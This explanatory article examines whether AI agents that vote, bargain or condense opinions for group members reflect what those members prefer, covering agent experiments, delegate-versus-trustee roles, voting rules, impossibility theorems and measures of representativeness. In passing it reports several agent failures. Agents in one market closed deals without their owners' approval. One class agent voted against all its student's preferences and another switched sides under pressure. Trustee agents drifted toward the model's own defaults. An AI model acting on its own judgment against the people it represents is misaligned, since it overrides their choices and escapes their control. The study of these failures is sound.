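# Do collective decisions made through AI agents reflect what members prefer? How to measure and test it

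## Background: from a member's wishes to a group decision

An AI agent is software that carries out tasks for a person with some independence. Most current agents run on a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to read and write ordinary language. Companies, university classes and online platforms have begun to let agents take part in group decisions, where each agent votes, argues or bargains on behalf of one person, called a member. It is still unclear whether the resulting decisions match what the members prefer, or how to check.

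A hypothetical housing cooperative of 100 households has a leaking roof and draughty windows, and its board proposes a renovation that would raise the monthly charge for ten years. Few members have time to read the engineer's report, so each lets an AI agent vote for them. The agent interviews its member for a few minutes, stores some notes, processes the proposal and the report, and votes yes or no. The proposal fails, with 45 votes for and 55 against. If the members had read the report and voted themselves, they would have passed it by 60 to 40. Something went wrong between the members' wishes and the count, but the board cannot tell what from the count alone.

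A member's wishes reach a group decision through several steps. An interview or other data captures part of what the member wants. The agent uses this material to build a working picture of the member, then uses that picture to produce an argument or a ballot. A ballot is the formal input to a decision, and can be a yes or no, a ranking, or a budget split. A rule combines all the ballots into one result, which then affects the members.

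### Voting, bargaining and condensing

Agents take part in group decisions in three ways. Some vote or deliberate. *Training AI to Govern for Us* describes a Stanford class in which thirty undergraduates built agents to vote on shareholder proposals, then watched them debate and trade votes in a simulated legislature. Others bargain. In *Project Deal* (2026), the AI company Anthropic ran a one-week market at its San Francisco office, where agents for 69 employees negotiated over real belongings and closed 186 deals without asking the employees to approve any. Finally, some systems condense what members say into a single text. *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the Habermas Machine, an AI mediator that drafts a consensus statement from people's written opinions and redrafts it after their critiques.

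In a condensing system, members write their own statements and have no personal agents, so the main risk is in how the system combines the statements. Habermolt, the public platform that Low and colleagues built, mixes the forms and is the fullest working example of the chain so far. Each user's agent interviews the user, keeps a memory of them, writes an opinion for each debate and ranks the statements that compete to become the group's position.

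### Where a mismatch can enter

Some members have no settled wish at the start. The Stanford group encountered this on many issues. Sometimes Claude, Anthropic's language model, stated a principle that felt right to the person when they read it. At other times, people felt that they were letting Claude think for them. In the second case, an agent may accurately represent a view that the interview produced.

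The choice of questions matters even for people who do have a view. Low and Duys, in *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives*, use the example of a debate on banning social media for children under 15. A parent leans towards a ban when asked how worried they are about children's mental health online, but against it when asked whether the state should decide what teenagers do online. In the cooperative, a member's agent could take opposite positions depending on whether the interview opens with the monthly charge or the mould in the bedroom.

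Interviews also leave things out. After about twenty questions, one Stanford student noticed that her agent kept returning to topics she had already covered in her opening paragraph. She told it to ask ten questions that would be hard for her, and it moved on to gun control and healthcare. It was later one of two agents, out of thirty, that matched their users on all ten test proposals, but two successes are too few to show that the interviewing style was the reason. The interviews for Project Deal lasted under ten minutes. One employee's agent had a good idea of his taste but lacked the information that he already owned a particular snowboard, and it bought him the same one.

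Systems differ in what the agent keeps from the interview. At Stanford, the class software stored each student's answers in a file and pasted the whole file into the agent's instructions. On Habermolt, the agent selects what goes into a free-text memory, so it may leave out a remark the user thought important. More personal data does not reliably make predictions more accurate. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) tested digital twins, which are models of particular people that predict their answers. Twins with rich personal data reached an average accuracy of 0.748, and twins with only demographic facts reached 0.746, a difference that chance could easily explain. Random answers scored 0.629 on the same scale.

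An agent can have an accurate picture of its member's preferences and still vote against them. In the Stanford legislature, the agents could make speeches and offer each other tokens for votes, while the students could watch but not intervene. One agent voted against every one of its student's preferences. Another switched sides on the proposal its student cared about most, with no clear justification. That student suspected that she had taught the agent her views but not how strongly she held them, so it gave way under pressure. Her explanation is plausible, but it is a guess based on a single run.

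A voting rule then turns the ballots into a decision. A yes-or-no ballot has no room for "yes, if the charge stays below a certain sum", and every voting rule discards some of what the ballots contain. Rules also need workarounds in practice. Habermolt finds its winner with the Schulze method, which compares the competing statements in pairs and needs a complete ranking from every agent. When someone adds a statement late, the platform places it in the middle of each earlier ranking, a position that reflects nobody's opinion, until the agent next updates the ranking. When agents argue before a text is drafted, their discussion acts as part of the rule. Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, ran thousands of discussions among agents for simulated people and found that the group's budget ended up closer to the wishes of those who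 had told their agents to write longer messages. Two equally accurate agents can therefore give their members unequal influence.

Several faults could explain the cooperative's missing yes votes and the 45 to 55 result. The interviews may have dwelt on cost. Members may have spoken at length about the cold, but the stored notes kept only "worried about charges". Or the notes may have been fine, and the language model behind all the agents may make them cautious when a proposal involves debt. Each fault needs a different repair. Faults can also offset one another. A cautious model and an interview that favours the project could together produce the right result, until the board changes one of them.

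Finding which step caused a fault requires a record of every step, and sometimes even that is not enough. Low and colleagues compared opinions that Habermolt agents wrote from memory with opinions they wrote after an interview on the specific topic. The opinions written from memory were more alike, with an average similarity of 0.745 against 0.649 on a scale where 1 means identical in content. This suggests that the language model's habits were filling in for the user's views. But four design choices affect how the user's views become an opinion (how the agent interviews, how it turns the transcript into an opinion, what it saves, and which debates it joins), and Low and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell from their comparison which mattered most.

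Members' satisfaction is also a poor guide to whether a decision reflects their preferences. In Project Deal, people whose agents ran on a weaker model got worse prices but rated their deals just as fair as people with stronger models did.

### Where the idea came from

People proposed software that acts for citizens in politics before the technology existed to support it. Anthis and colleagues trace the idea to papers on "e-democracy" in 2005 and "deliberationware" in 2007. Most later work cites César Hidalgo's version, augmented democracy. Hidalgo, director of the Center for Collective Learning, first proposed it to friends in January 2018 and then presented it in a TED talk, *A bold idea to replace politicians*.

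Hidalgo argued that direct democracy, in which citizens vote on every law, fails because people do not have time to read so many laws, even with better communication. In the 114th US Congress, the House of Representatives considered more than 6,000 bills and the Senate more than 3,000. He proposed giving each citizen a software representative that represents nobody else, which would create a senate with as many senators as citizens. People would train their representatives on data they chose to share, such as reading habits or psychological tests, and pick the prediction algorithm from an open market. They could then let the representative vote automatically or have it ask them before each vote.

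The proposal was more modest than the talk's title suggested. In *Augmented Democracy*, Hidalgo explained that he wanted unofficial, nonbinding systems in which software would predict how each user would vote on a bill and the user would correct its mistakes. He also conceded that the technology was "not yet ready for creating competent digital twins". He thought it needed a way to turn both the text of a law and a person's preferences into forms that a computer could match.

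Language models supply much of that. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) says they suit the role because they process ordinary language, combine different kinds of information and hold a conversation. A member can explain a view in their own words, and the same model can read a forty-page proposal written after the member spoke. Making a representative now takes little work. In the Stanford class, the students did not train a model but talked to a small commercial one, Claude Haiku 4.5, for part of an afternoon, and the resulting file was the representative.

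### Delegate or trustee

Judging whether an agent voted correctly for its member requires first settling what role it was meant to play. Political theorists distinguish a delegate, who follows the member's instructions, from a trustee, who does what serves the member even if the member would instruct otherwise.

*Speech to the Electors of Bristol* is the classic defence of the trustee. Edmund Burke gave it on 3 November 1774 to the voters who had just elected him to the British Parliament. His fellow member for the city had spoken in favour of binding instructions from voters. Burke replied that a representative owes voters his judgment as well as his effort, and "betrays, instead of serving you, if he sacrifices it to your opinion". He granted that the voters' will should prevail if government were a matter of will. But he took government to be a matter of reason, and he argued that instructions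 settle the question before the discussion starts and leave the decision to people who may be three hundred miles from the arguments. According to an editor's note to the speech, Burke acted against the voters' wishes on several issues, saw that he could not win Bristol again in 1780, and withdrew to a safe seat.

Whether an AI agent acts as a delegate or a trustee can change its vote. In *From Delegates to Trustees*, Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025) wrote profiles of 100 imaginary American voters and had four language models, all since superseded, vote for them in both roles. As a delegate, the model predicted how the person would vote. As a trustee, it estimated how well off the person would be in the near and distant future after a yes vote and after a no vote, then chose the option with the higher weighted total. On a proposal to increase immigration, support averaged 59% among the delegates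 and 92% among the trustees that put the weight on the long term.

Without a voter profile, the models favoured more immigration, and on contested issues generally, the trustee votes moved towards the model's default position. With Republican profiles, agreement with that default rose from 19% to 62%, while with Democratic profiles it fell from 92% to 86%. The trustees also moved towards the experts on questions where experts largely agree, such as cutting carbon emissions, which is the best argument for having trustees. Because the voters were imaginary, the experiment cannot show whether the trustees served anyone's interests or whether the delegates predicted anyone's vote. It does show that when a designer leaves the agent's role vague, the model's defaults partly determine the decision.

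Burke thought a member of Parliament, as a trustee, should put the good of the nation above that of Bristol, and he rejected the idea of Parliament as "a congress of ambassadors". The trustee agents of Fulay and colleagues instead look after one voter each. If a member of the cooperative says no to any higher charge but plans to stay for twenty years, a delegate would vote no, while a trustee agent might vote yes because lower heating bills would repay the charge. If the member is moving out next spring, the trustee agent would have good reason to vote no, but Burke's trustee might still vote yes for the sake of the building.

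Most tests compare the agent's vote with the member's own answer, which treats the agent as a delegate. The member's answer is the reference preference, the measure of what the member wants that testers use to check the agent or the outcome. A trustee that overrules its member will look inaccurate on such a test even when it is doing its job. A fair test of a trustee would need a different reference, such as what the member says after reading the engineer's report.

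### What a match can mean

Even with the role settled, "the agents got it right" can mean several things that come apart.

Individual fidelity is the share of ballots on which an agent matches its member. The Stanford students had voted on ten proposals in a survey before the class, without knowing that their answers would later be used to test the agents. Their agents matched them on 62% of the votes on average, compared with about 50% for coin-flipping. This margin may overstate how well the agents captured individual preferences, because an agent that always gave the popular answer would also beat a coin on a proposal that most students liked.

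Aggregate accuracy is how close the totals from the agents' ballots come to the totals from the members' ballots. It can be perfect even when individual fidelity is poor. Suppose the cooperative's 100 members would vote 60 to 40 for the renovation. If twenty agents vote no for members who would vote yes, and twenty others vote yes for members who would vote no, the total is still 60 to 40, but only 60 agents voted as their members would have. If the twenty lost yes votes all belong to top-floor households under the leaking roof, the correct total also hides a group error, because the agents understate the top floor's support for the renovation.

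*When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) argues that predictions can produce correct totals while containing no information about the particular people. Conversely, if every prediction is biased in the same direction, the totals are wrong, but the predictions may still rank people correctly from most to least in favour. Adding more ballots does not cancel this systematic error.

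Individual scores can also overstate how well an agent predicts a member's answers. *Mind the Gaps* (2026) cites a set of digital twins that reached 87.7% of the highest accuracy possible given how consistently people answer. On new kinds of questions, the answers of twins of the same people had a correlation of only about 0.20 with the real answers, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no relation. New questions matter most to a cooperative because it would use agents for votes that members have not already cast.

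Outcome equivalence means that a decision rule gives the same result, or an equally good one, whether members or their agents take part. In *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) formally define this idea and argue for judging representatives by the results they lead to, not by whether they copy a person's words.

The condition is harder to meet when the vote is close. If the members would split 51 to 49 in favour, two agents that wrongly vote no are enough to defeat the renovation, even though the other 98 vote correctly. If the members would split 80 to 20, four in ten agents in each camp could vote the wrong way and the renovation would still pass by 56 to 44. A cooperative that tested its agents on one popular proposal and got the right result would therefore have learned very little about how they would handle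 a close one.

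## Theory: what a voting rule can and cannot preserve

With two options, majority rule is the only method that treats all members alike and both options alike, never makes an option lose because it gained a supporter, and lets one extra vote break a tie. With three or more options, sensible methods can pick different winners from the same ballots. Even if agents reproduced every member's ranking perfectly, the community would still have to decide what counts as its collective preference.

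### One set of ballots, three winners

Suppose the cooperative's board replaces the failed proposal with three plans. Plan A patches the roof, plan B repairs the roof and replaces the windows, and plan C does all of that and adds a new heating system. Every agent now works perfectly, so the 100 ballots are exactly those the members would have cast:

- 40 members rank A over B over C.
- 35 members rank C over B over A.
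- 25 members rank B over C over A.

Plurality counts only first choices. It elects A with 40 votes, ahead of C with 35 and B with 25, although 60 members rank A last.

Instant runoff removes the option with the fewest first choices and transfers each of its ballots to that voter's next choice, repeating until one option has a majority. Here B drops out, its 25 ballots go to C, and C beats A by 60 to 40.

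The Borda count gives each option points based on its position in each member's ranking. With three options, first place earns two points, second place one and last place none. B wins with 125 points, while C has 95 and A has 80.

Pairwise majority compares the options two at a time. B beats A by 60 to 40 and C by 65 to 35. An option that beats every other option head to head is called a Condorcet winner. Borda and pairwise majority choose the same winner here, but they don't always. In a 21-voter example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods*, one candidate is the Condorcet winner, but another wins the Borda count by 44 points to 38. Theorists still disagree about which of the two should win.

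The rules also differ in how many wrong ballots it takes to change the result:

| Rule | Winner | Fewest wrong ballots that would elect another plan |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | A | 3 |
| Instant runoff | C | 6 |
| Borda | B | 11 |
| Pairwise majority | B | 11 |

If three agents wrongly put C first for members who prefer A, plurality elects C by 38 to 37. With the same three errors, B still wins under Borda and pairwise majority. Equally accurate agents can therefore achieve outcome equivalence under one rule but not another. These figures assume the most damaging errors, and it would usually take more random mistakes to change the outcome.

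### Cycles and the Schulze method

Sometimes no option beats every other in a one-on-one majority vote. Suppose one voter ranks A over B over C, another ranks B over C over A, and a third ranks C over A over B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Whichever option the group picks, a majority prefers a different one. Condorcet described this cycle in 1785.

Habermolt picks its winning statement with the Schulze method, which was designed to handle cycles. *The Schulze Method of Voting* (Schulze, 2018) defines the ranking using chains of pairwise victories as well as direct contests. A chain is as strong as its weakest victory. One option ranks above another if the strongest chain from the first to the second is stronger than the strongest chain from the second to the first.

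Suppose 40 members rank C over A over B, 35 rank B over C over A, and 25 rank A over B over C. Then 75 members prefer C to A, 65 prefer A to B, and 60 prefer B to C. A chain is as strong as its weakest link, so the chain from C through A to B has a strength of 65. That is more than B's direct victory of 60 over C, so C ranks above B. C also ranks above A, because its direct victory of 75 is stronger than the chain from A through B to C, which has a strength of 60. C therefore wins, even though 60 of the 100 members prefer B to C.

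In the three-voter cycle every link has the same strength, so the method produces a tie and the group needs some way to break it. The method always elects a Condorcet winner when one exists, so it would choose B from the cooperative's original ballots. By Schulze's count in October 2026, more than 200 organisations with over four million members use the method.

### Two limits on every rule

The economist Kenneth Arrow asked whether any procedure could turn individual rankings into a group ranking without such problems. He proved that none can if there are more than two options and the procedure has to meet five conditions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) sets out for a finite group of people whose rankings may include ties:

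- **Unrestricted domain:** the procedure works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- **Social ordering:** the result is always a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
- **Weak Pareto:** if everyone strictly prefers one option to another, so does the group ranking.
- **Non-dictatorship:** there is no person whose strict preferences the group ranking follows whatever the others want.
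- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** the group's order of two options depends only on how each person orders those two.

Plurality breaks the independence condition on the cooperative's ballots. Suppose the 25 members who rank B first come to prefer C to B. They preferred C to A all along, so their view of those two plans hasn't changed. Yet the plurality result changes from A leading C by 40 to 35 to C leading A by 60 to 40. An agent's mistake about one plan can therefore decide the contest between two others, so testers need to check whole rankings.

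Voters may also have a reason to submit a false ranking. Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, proved that this problem affects all significant voting systems "in which chance plays no role", and Mark Satterthwaite published a proof in 1975. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, as stated by Conitzer and Walsh, in *Barriers to Manipulation in Voting*, covers rules that always return a single winner, allow three or more options and accept any rankings. Every such rule has at least one of these defects:

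- One fixed voter's favourite always wins.
- Some option can never win.
- In some situation, a voter can get a result they prefer by misreporting their ranking.

Instant runoff has the last of these. It elects C, the plan that 40 of the cooperative's members like least. If eight of those 40 put B first instead of A, the first count becomes 32 for A, 33 for B and 35 for C. A drops out and B beats C by 65 to 35, a result all 40 prefer. Seven false ballots would not change the winner, so once seven members have switched, the eighth can change it alone.

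A tester who compared the ballots with the members' sincere rankings would mark all eight agents wrong, so a test has to record what members want separately from how their agents vote. The board also has to say in advance whether agents may vote tactically. Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues (2026) designed a benchmark to test whether language models find tactical ballots, in *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?*

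There are ways around the theorem, but each has a drawback. One relies on preferences having a simple structure. The cooperative's plans run from cheap to expensive, and every member likes plans less the further they are from that member's favourite. Conitzer and Walsh explain that in such cases a group can order voters by their favourite option and choose the middle voter's favourite. Here that is B, and nobody can gain by lying. This method fails when members' preferences do not fit on a single line.

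Another way is to pick the winner partly by chance. But Gibbard proved in 1977 that such a rule gives nobody a reason to lie only if it amounts to choosing at random among rules under which only one person's vote counts and rules under which only two options can win.

Finding a useful false ballot under instant runoff is computationally hard in general, but this gives little protection to a group choosing among three plans, because an agent that knows the other ballots has only six rankings to try. Conitzer and Walsh warn that tactical voting puts less informed voters at a disadvantage. Among agents, the disadvantage could fall on members whose agents run on weaker models.

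### How strongly members care

A ranking shows which plan a member prefers but not by how much. Utility, a number for how much an option is worth to someone, can express that strength of preference. Arrow left it out on purpose because, in his view, "it seems to make no sense to add the utility of one individual" to that of another. Many researchers do add utilities, because otherwise a mild preference counts as much as an urgent need.

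Suppose the 40 members who rank A first each value A at 10, B at 1 and C at 0, perhaps because they have low incomes and can't afford the higher charge. The other 60 members each value their first choice at 6, their second at 5 and their last at 0. The totals are 400 for A, 365 for B and 335 for C, so A has the highest total even though 60 members rank it last.

Distortion is the best achievable total utility divided by the total from the option the rule chooses, so a distortion of 1 means the rule chose the best option. Choosing B gives a distortion of 400/365, or about 1.10, and choosing C gives about 1.19.

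The result depends on how much members value each option, which the ballots do not record. If the 40 members also valued their options at 6, 5 and 0, their rankings would be the same, but the totals would be 240 for A, 525 for B and 335 for C. Choosing A would then have a distortion of about 2.19. The board cannot tell these two situations apart, even if every agent copies its member's ranking perfectly.

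### Worst cases

Rankings don't reveal voters' exact utilities, so theorists ask how badly a rule that uses only rankings could do. Ariel Procaccia and Jeffrey Rosenschein introduced distortion in 2006 to measure this. Most work assumes that each voter's utilities sum to one, so that nobody gains influence by using bigger numbers. In the cooperative, each member's utilities sum to 11, and dividing them by 11 would not change any of the ratios above.

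With *m* options, the distortion of plurality is at most *m*², or 9 with three options. The winner is the first choice of at least 1/*m* of the voters. Each of them values it at 1/*m* or more, because it is their favourite and their utilities sum to one. The winner's average utility across all voters is therefore at least 1/*m*², and no option's average can exceed 1. No rule without randomness can have distortion that grows more slowly than *m*², according to *Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice* (2025), which credits the result to Caragiannis and colleagues.

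Rules that use a lottery can do much better, but Boutilier and colleagues proved that the distortion of such rules must still grow at least in proportion to the square root of *m*. *Optimized Distortion and Proportional Fairness in Voting* (2022) puts the lowest possible distortion between half and twice that square root, or between 1.5 and 6 for nine options. For two options, it is exactly 1.5.

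Later work has not changed these growth rates but has made them more useful in practice. *Computational Aspects of Distortion* (Ebadian, Latifian and colleagues, 2026) shows how to find the worst case for a particular set of ballots. It proves that the worst case always occurs when each voter values some number of their top options equally and the rest at zero, which leaves few cases to check.

For the cooperative's ballots, that result gives a worst-case distortion of 5.80 for B, 4.86 for C and 4.56 for A. B's worst case occurs if the 40 members care only about A, the 35 care only about C, and the 25 value all three plans equally. By this standard A is the safest single choice, even though it loses to both other plans head to head.

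A different assumption about utilities favours B. In the metric approach, voters and options are points in a space, such as a political spectrum, and each voter ranks the options from nearest to farthest. A smaller average distance between the voters and the winner is better, so distortion becomes the voters' total distance to the winner divided by the smallest total for any option.

Suppose two voters disagree about two options and the rule picks A. The voter who prefers B may be at B, two steps from A, while the other is halfway between them, one step from each. The total distance is 3 to A and 1 to B, so the distortion is 3. If the rule picked B instead, the same example with A and B swapped would also give 3, so no rule without chance can guarantee less than 3. A coin toss would have an expected distortion of 2 in this example.

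*Stable Voting Rules on the Edge of Optimal Metric Distortion* (Cai, Frank and colleagues, 2026) reviews the search for the best possible guarantee. In 2015, Anshelevich, Bhardwaj and Postl proved a lower limit of 3 on distortion, and in 2020, Gkatzelis, Halpern and Shah found a rule that reaches it. A Condorcet winner's distortion is also at most 3, so B has that guarantee.

The best guarantee for lotteries fell from 3 to about 2.753 in 2024 and to 2.5 in 2026, before Cai and colleagues lowered it to 2.1248. The main ideas in their analysis came from two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. No lottery can do better than 2.11264, so little further improvement is possible. Seddighin and Seddighin (2026), in *Beating Metric Distortion 3 by Randomizing over Two Candidates*, point out that such lotteries may give a chance of winning to candidates that most voters find unacceptable.

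Worst cases may also be rare. *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (2026) studies a model in which votes are partly random. In this model, distortion does not grow with the number of options under the Borda count or under Copeland's rule, which elects the option with the most pairwise victories.

The simplest remedy is to ask members for more than a ranking. In *The Distortion of Threshold Approval Multiwinner Voting* (2026), voters are given several thresholds and mark which options they value above each one. When the group selects only a few of the *m* options, the best lottery's distortion with *t* thresholds grows as *m* to the power 1/(*t*+1). With 64 options, and ignoring constant factors, that is 8 for one threshold and 4 for two. An agent could ask its member for these marks during the interview, but testers would then have to check how accurately it reports the strength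 of the member's preferences as well as their ranking.

### Choosing several options

A group sometimes chooses several options at once, as when it decides which repairs to fund or who sits on the board. It may then want proportional representation, where members who agree with one another control a share of the selection that matches their share of the membership.

Suppose A, B and C were people standing for two seats on the cooperative's board. Under the single transferable vote, a common proportional method, any candidate with more than a third of the first choices wins a seat. A has 40 and C has 35, so they win both seats. B gets no seat, even though B would beat either of them head to head.

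Proportionality can also conflict with maximizing total utility. Suppose the cooperative can fund ten small projects. Sixty members want only garden projects, 40 want only workshop projects, and each funded project is worth one point to every member who wants it. Funding the ten most popular projects gives a total of 600 points, but all ten are garden projects and the 40 workshop supporters get nothing. A proportional split of six garden and four workshop projects gives 520 points, a distortion of about 1.15. Both results count the votes correctly, so the members have to decide which they consider fair. The same choice arises when a system selects a representative set of statements from what members wrote.

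The choice of voting rule affects what a test can detect. Suppose ten of the 40 workshop supporters have agents that wrongly vote for garden projects. If the ten most popular projects win, the outcome does not change, so a tester who looks only at outcomes will miss the errors in this group. Under the proportional rule, the workshop supporters lose one of their four projects.

### When the choice of rule matters little

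Arrow's theorem concerns procedures that have to work for every possible combination of rankings, but a community only has to deal with the ballots it receives. Different voting rules can pick the same winner from those ballots. If 20 of the 40 members who rank A first put B first and A second instead, B wins under plurality, instant runoff, Borda, pairwise majority and Schulze. This is a reason to doubt the view, held by some theorists following the political scientist William Riker, that the theorem shows government by the will of the people to be an incoherent idea. If they were right, there would be no popular will for agents to match.

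There is little evidence on how often rules agree in practice. Schulze cites random simulations in which the Schulze method and the minimax method, which elects the option whose worst pairwise defeat is smallest, agreed almost 99% of the time. However, the Schulze method is a slight modification of minimax, so close agreement is unsurprising, and we can't infer from it how often plurality and Borda would agree.

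A community can check whether its agents or its voting rule are responsible for a result by running a trial in which members and agents both submit rankings. The board counts each set of ballots under every rule it would accept as fair. If the members' ballots elect B under all of these rules and the agents' ballots elect A under some, the agents caused the difference. If the members' own ballots elect different winners under different rules, better agents will not settle which plan should win, and the board has to choose a rule. It should choose before anyone sees the ballots, because anyone who had seen the cooperative's 100 rankings could make plan A, B or C win by proposing the rule that elects it.

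## Theory: when an agent counts as a faithful stand-in

A trial in which members and agents both vote needs a standard for deciding whether the agents did well enough. The obvious standard requires each agent to do exactly what its member would have done. Jarrett and colleagues precisely define an alternative, outcome equivalence, which compares the group's outcomes instead of individual actions.

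### The parts of a group decision

In this framework, each participant has a type, which describes how much that person would like each possible outcome. A social choice function maps everyone's types to an outcome. It is an ideal because no real group can observe its members' types directly.

Groups therefore need a mechanism, a procedure that takes the current situation and everyone's latest actions and produces the next situation. An action can be a ballot, a speech or a written comment. A participant's behaviour is the probability that they take each action in each situation, and the behaviour profile is the collection of everyone's behaviours. The outcome function takes this profile and gives the probability of each outcome at the end of the process.

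In the cooperative's vote on plans A, B and C, a member's type is how much they value each plan, their behaviour is how they fill in the ballot, and the mechanism is how the ballots are counted. This process has a single round, but a debate followed by a vote has several, and a remark in an early round changes what people respond to later.

When an agent acts in a member's place, one behaviour in the profile changes, but every member's type stays the same. The outcome still affects the members, so their payoffs, or utilities, still count.

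### Same actions, same transitions, same final payoffs

Jarrett and colleagues compare three standards for an agent that replaces a member. The strictest requires that, in every situation, the agent take each action with the same probability as the member. They call such an agent a digital clone.

The same-transitions standard holds if replacing members with agents leaves the expected scores at the next step unchanged, for every scorecard and every mechanism in an agreed set. A scorecard gives each member a number for every combination of situation and actions.

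The same-final-payoffs standard requires only that every member can expect the same payoff at the end of the process, whatever the intermediate steps, again for every mechanism in the set.

A clone meets all three standards. If the set contains every conceivable mechanism and scorecard, only a clone can pass the same-transitions test, because any difference in behaviour changes the score on some scorecard. An agent can meet the final-payoffs standard without being a clone. In the proof, each statement has a part that affects the outcome, such as its content, and a part that does not, such as its tone. If an agent reproduces its member's content perfectly but always writes in the same polite tone, the final payoffs stay the same, but a scorecard that counts tone shows a difference after one step.

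Requiring an agent to copy a person's words is therefore too strict. A member might write "its too dear" and the agent "the monthly charge is too high", and both would have the same effect on the decision.

Copying is also too weak a standard when the copy is imperfect, as every real one is. An agent that acts as its member would in 95% of rounds has only about a 60% chance of doing so for ten rounds in a row, and one departure can change where the discussion goes. Errors can change the outcome even in a single round, as in the cooperative's plurality vote, where three wrong ballots out of 100 changed the winner from A to C.

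### Measuring the gap

To turn the final-payoffs standard into a measure, Jarrett and colleagues compare the payoffs members can expect when they act themselves with those they can expect when agents act. They do this for every mechanism and payoff function under consideration and keep the largest gap:

Representativity(π\*, π̃) = max over τ and Q of L( E[Q(ω)] under π\*, E[Q(ω)] under π̃ )

Here π\* is the members' behaviour profile and π̃ is the profile with agents in it. τ is the mechanism, ω is the outcome, Q gives each member's payoff, and E is the expected value. L measures how far apart the two sets of payoffs are. Despite the name, a higher number is worse, and zero is perfect.

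The measured gap depends on the choice of L. In the earlier case, A's 40 supporters value A at 10 and C at 0, and nobody else values any plan above 6. When the three errors replace A with C, the average payoff falls from 4.00 to 3.35, a gap of 0.65. But each of A's supporters loses 10 points, while everyone else gains 5 or 6. Averaging the absolute changes, so that gains don't offset losses, gives a gap of 7.35.

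The score also depends on which mechanisms are in the set. With the same three errors, the gap is zero under the Borda count or the Schulze method, because B wins either way. Because the score is the maximum gap across the set, one fragile rule can determine it, so a board should include only rules it might use. A set that is too narrow can make agents seem more faithful than they are. If its only rule always picked plan A, every agent would count as a perfect representative.

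The measure is also circular. It requires the members' payoffs, but a board uses agents precisely because it doesn't know how much each member values each plan.

### A test with written critiques

In their experiment, Jarrett and colleagues filled this gap with a payoff model, a language model that predicts how strongly a person would agree with a statement. The approach comes from *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues, 2022). Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues had participants rate statements on a seven-point agreement scale, then trained a model to predict from a person's written opinion which of two statements that person would prefer.

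The data came from an exercise in which groups of three to five people in Britain wrote opinions on a political question. A mediator like the Habermas Machine drafted a consensus statement and revised it after the participants critiqued it. The dataset covered 1,662 sessions and 2,290 people. Jarrett and colleagues set aside 330 sessions with 462 people for testing, so none of the people or questions in the test had appeared in the agents' training data.

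The agents replaced people only in writing the critiques. Each agent read the question, its person's opinion on that question, the draft, and what the same person had written in other debates. This was the best combination the researchers tried. Agents given demographic facts instead of the person's writing from other debates did much worse.

The researchers used two sizes of language model, with 1 billion and 30 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They compared untuned versions with versions fine-tuned, or trained further, on participants' critiques. One participant accepted a wealth tax but worried that a severe one would drive rich people and their money abroad. The large fine-tuned agent made the same point. The small fine-tuned agent only praised the draft for capturing the nuances, and the small untuned one went off topic, discussing £45 billion of revenue and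 infrastructure.

There were two measures of the critiques themselves. The first was the probability each model assigned to the person's real critique. For the second, PaLM 2, a much larger language model, compared the agent's critique with the person's own. Fine-tuning and larger model size both improved the results.

The researchers then gave the agents' critiques to the mediator and compared the revised statement with the one it had produced from the real critiques. According to the payoff model, untuned agents clearly reduced participants' agreement with the statement, while fine-tuned agents reduced it little or not at all, whether agents replaced one person in the group or everyone. The researchers also used PaLM 2 to compare the statements. The result fell 13% short of the best achievable score when the weakest agent, the small untuned one, replaced one person's critique, and 30% short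 when such agents replaced all the critiques.

The 13% figure reflects the mediator more than the agents. Jarrett and colleagues observed that outlying critiques had little effect on the revised statement, so one bad agent could do little harm. An outcome test cannot distinguish a faithful agent from one with no influence. People's original opinions probably influenced the statement more than their critiques did. Bakker and colleagues found that participants were more likely to dissent from a consensus statement when the model had written it without their opinions.

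The test was also easier than the task a cooperative would give its agents, because each agent could read a view its participant had just written on the exact question. The experiment used a single mechanism, so the gaps it found are not worst cases. The training rewarded matching people's words, although the measure concerns outcomes. The agents, the mediator and the payoff model are all derived from one language model, Chinchilla. If the payoff model and an agent misrepresented a person's preferences in the same way, the measure would not detect the resulting harm.

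No participant rated the statements that the agents helped to produce, and Jarrett and colleagues accept that human endorsement is the strongest basis for calling something a representative. They intended the agents for simulating decisions before people make them, and they do not advocate replacing people with agents.

### How random errors pass through a vote

Studying a yes-or-no vote doesn't require knowing payoffs, because the only question is whether the side most members favour wins. If 55% of members favour a proposal and each agent matches its member 62% of the time, the average for the Stanford class, then the agents of yes voters cast yes votes for 34.1% of the membership (0.55 × 0.62). The agents of no voters add 17.1% by mistake (0.45 × 0.38), so the expected yes share is 51.2%.

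When most members would vote yes, agents misread more yes voters than no voters, so the errors only partly cancel. If *y* is the true yes share and every agent has the same error rate *e*, the expected yes share in the agents' votes is ½ + (1 − 2*e*)(*y* − ½). With an error rate of 38%, a true yes share of 55% becomes an expected share of 51.2%.

Whether 1.2 points is enough depends on group size. If the agents err independently, the right side wins about 56% of the time with 100 members, ties about 8% and loses the rest. With 10,000 members, it wins about 99% of the time. The expected lead is the same, but the typical chance variation in the yes share falls from about 4.9 points to 0.5.

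This resembles a theorem that Condorcet published in 1785 (*Jury Theorems*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2021). If voters are equally reliable, each is more likely to be right than wrong, and their errors are independent, the majority's chance of being right rises towards certainty as the group grows. Condorcet's voters all sought one correct answer, such as whether a defendant is guilty, whereas each agent's correct answer is its own member's preference. Large numbers help for the same reason in both cases.

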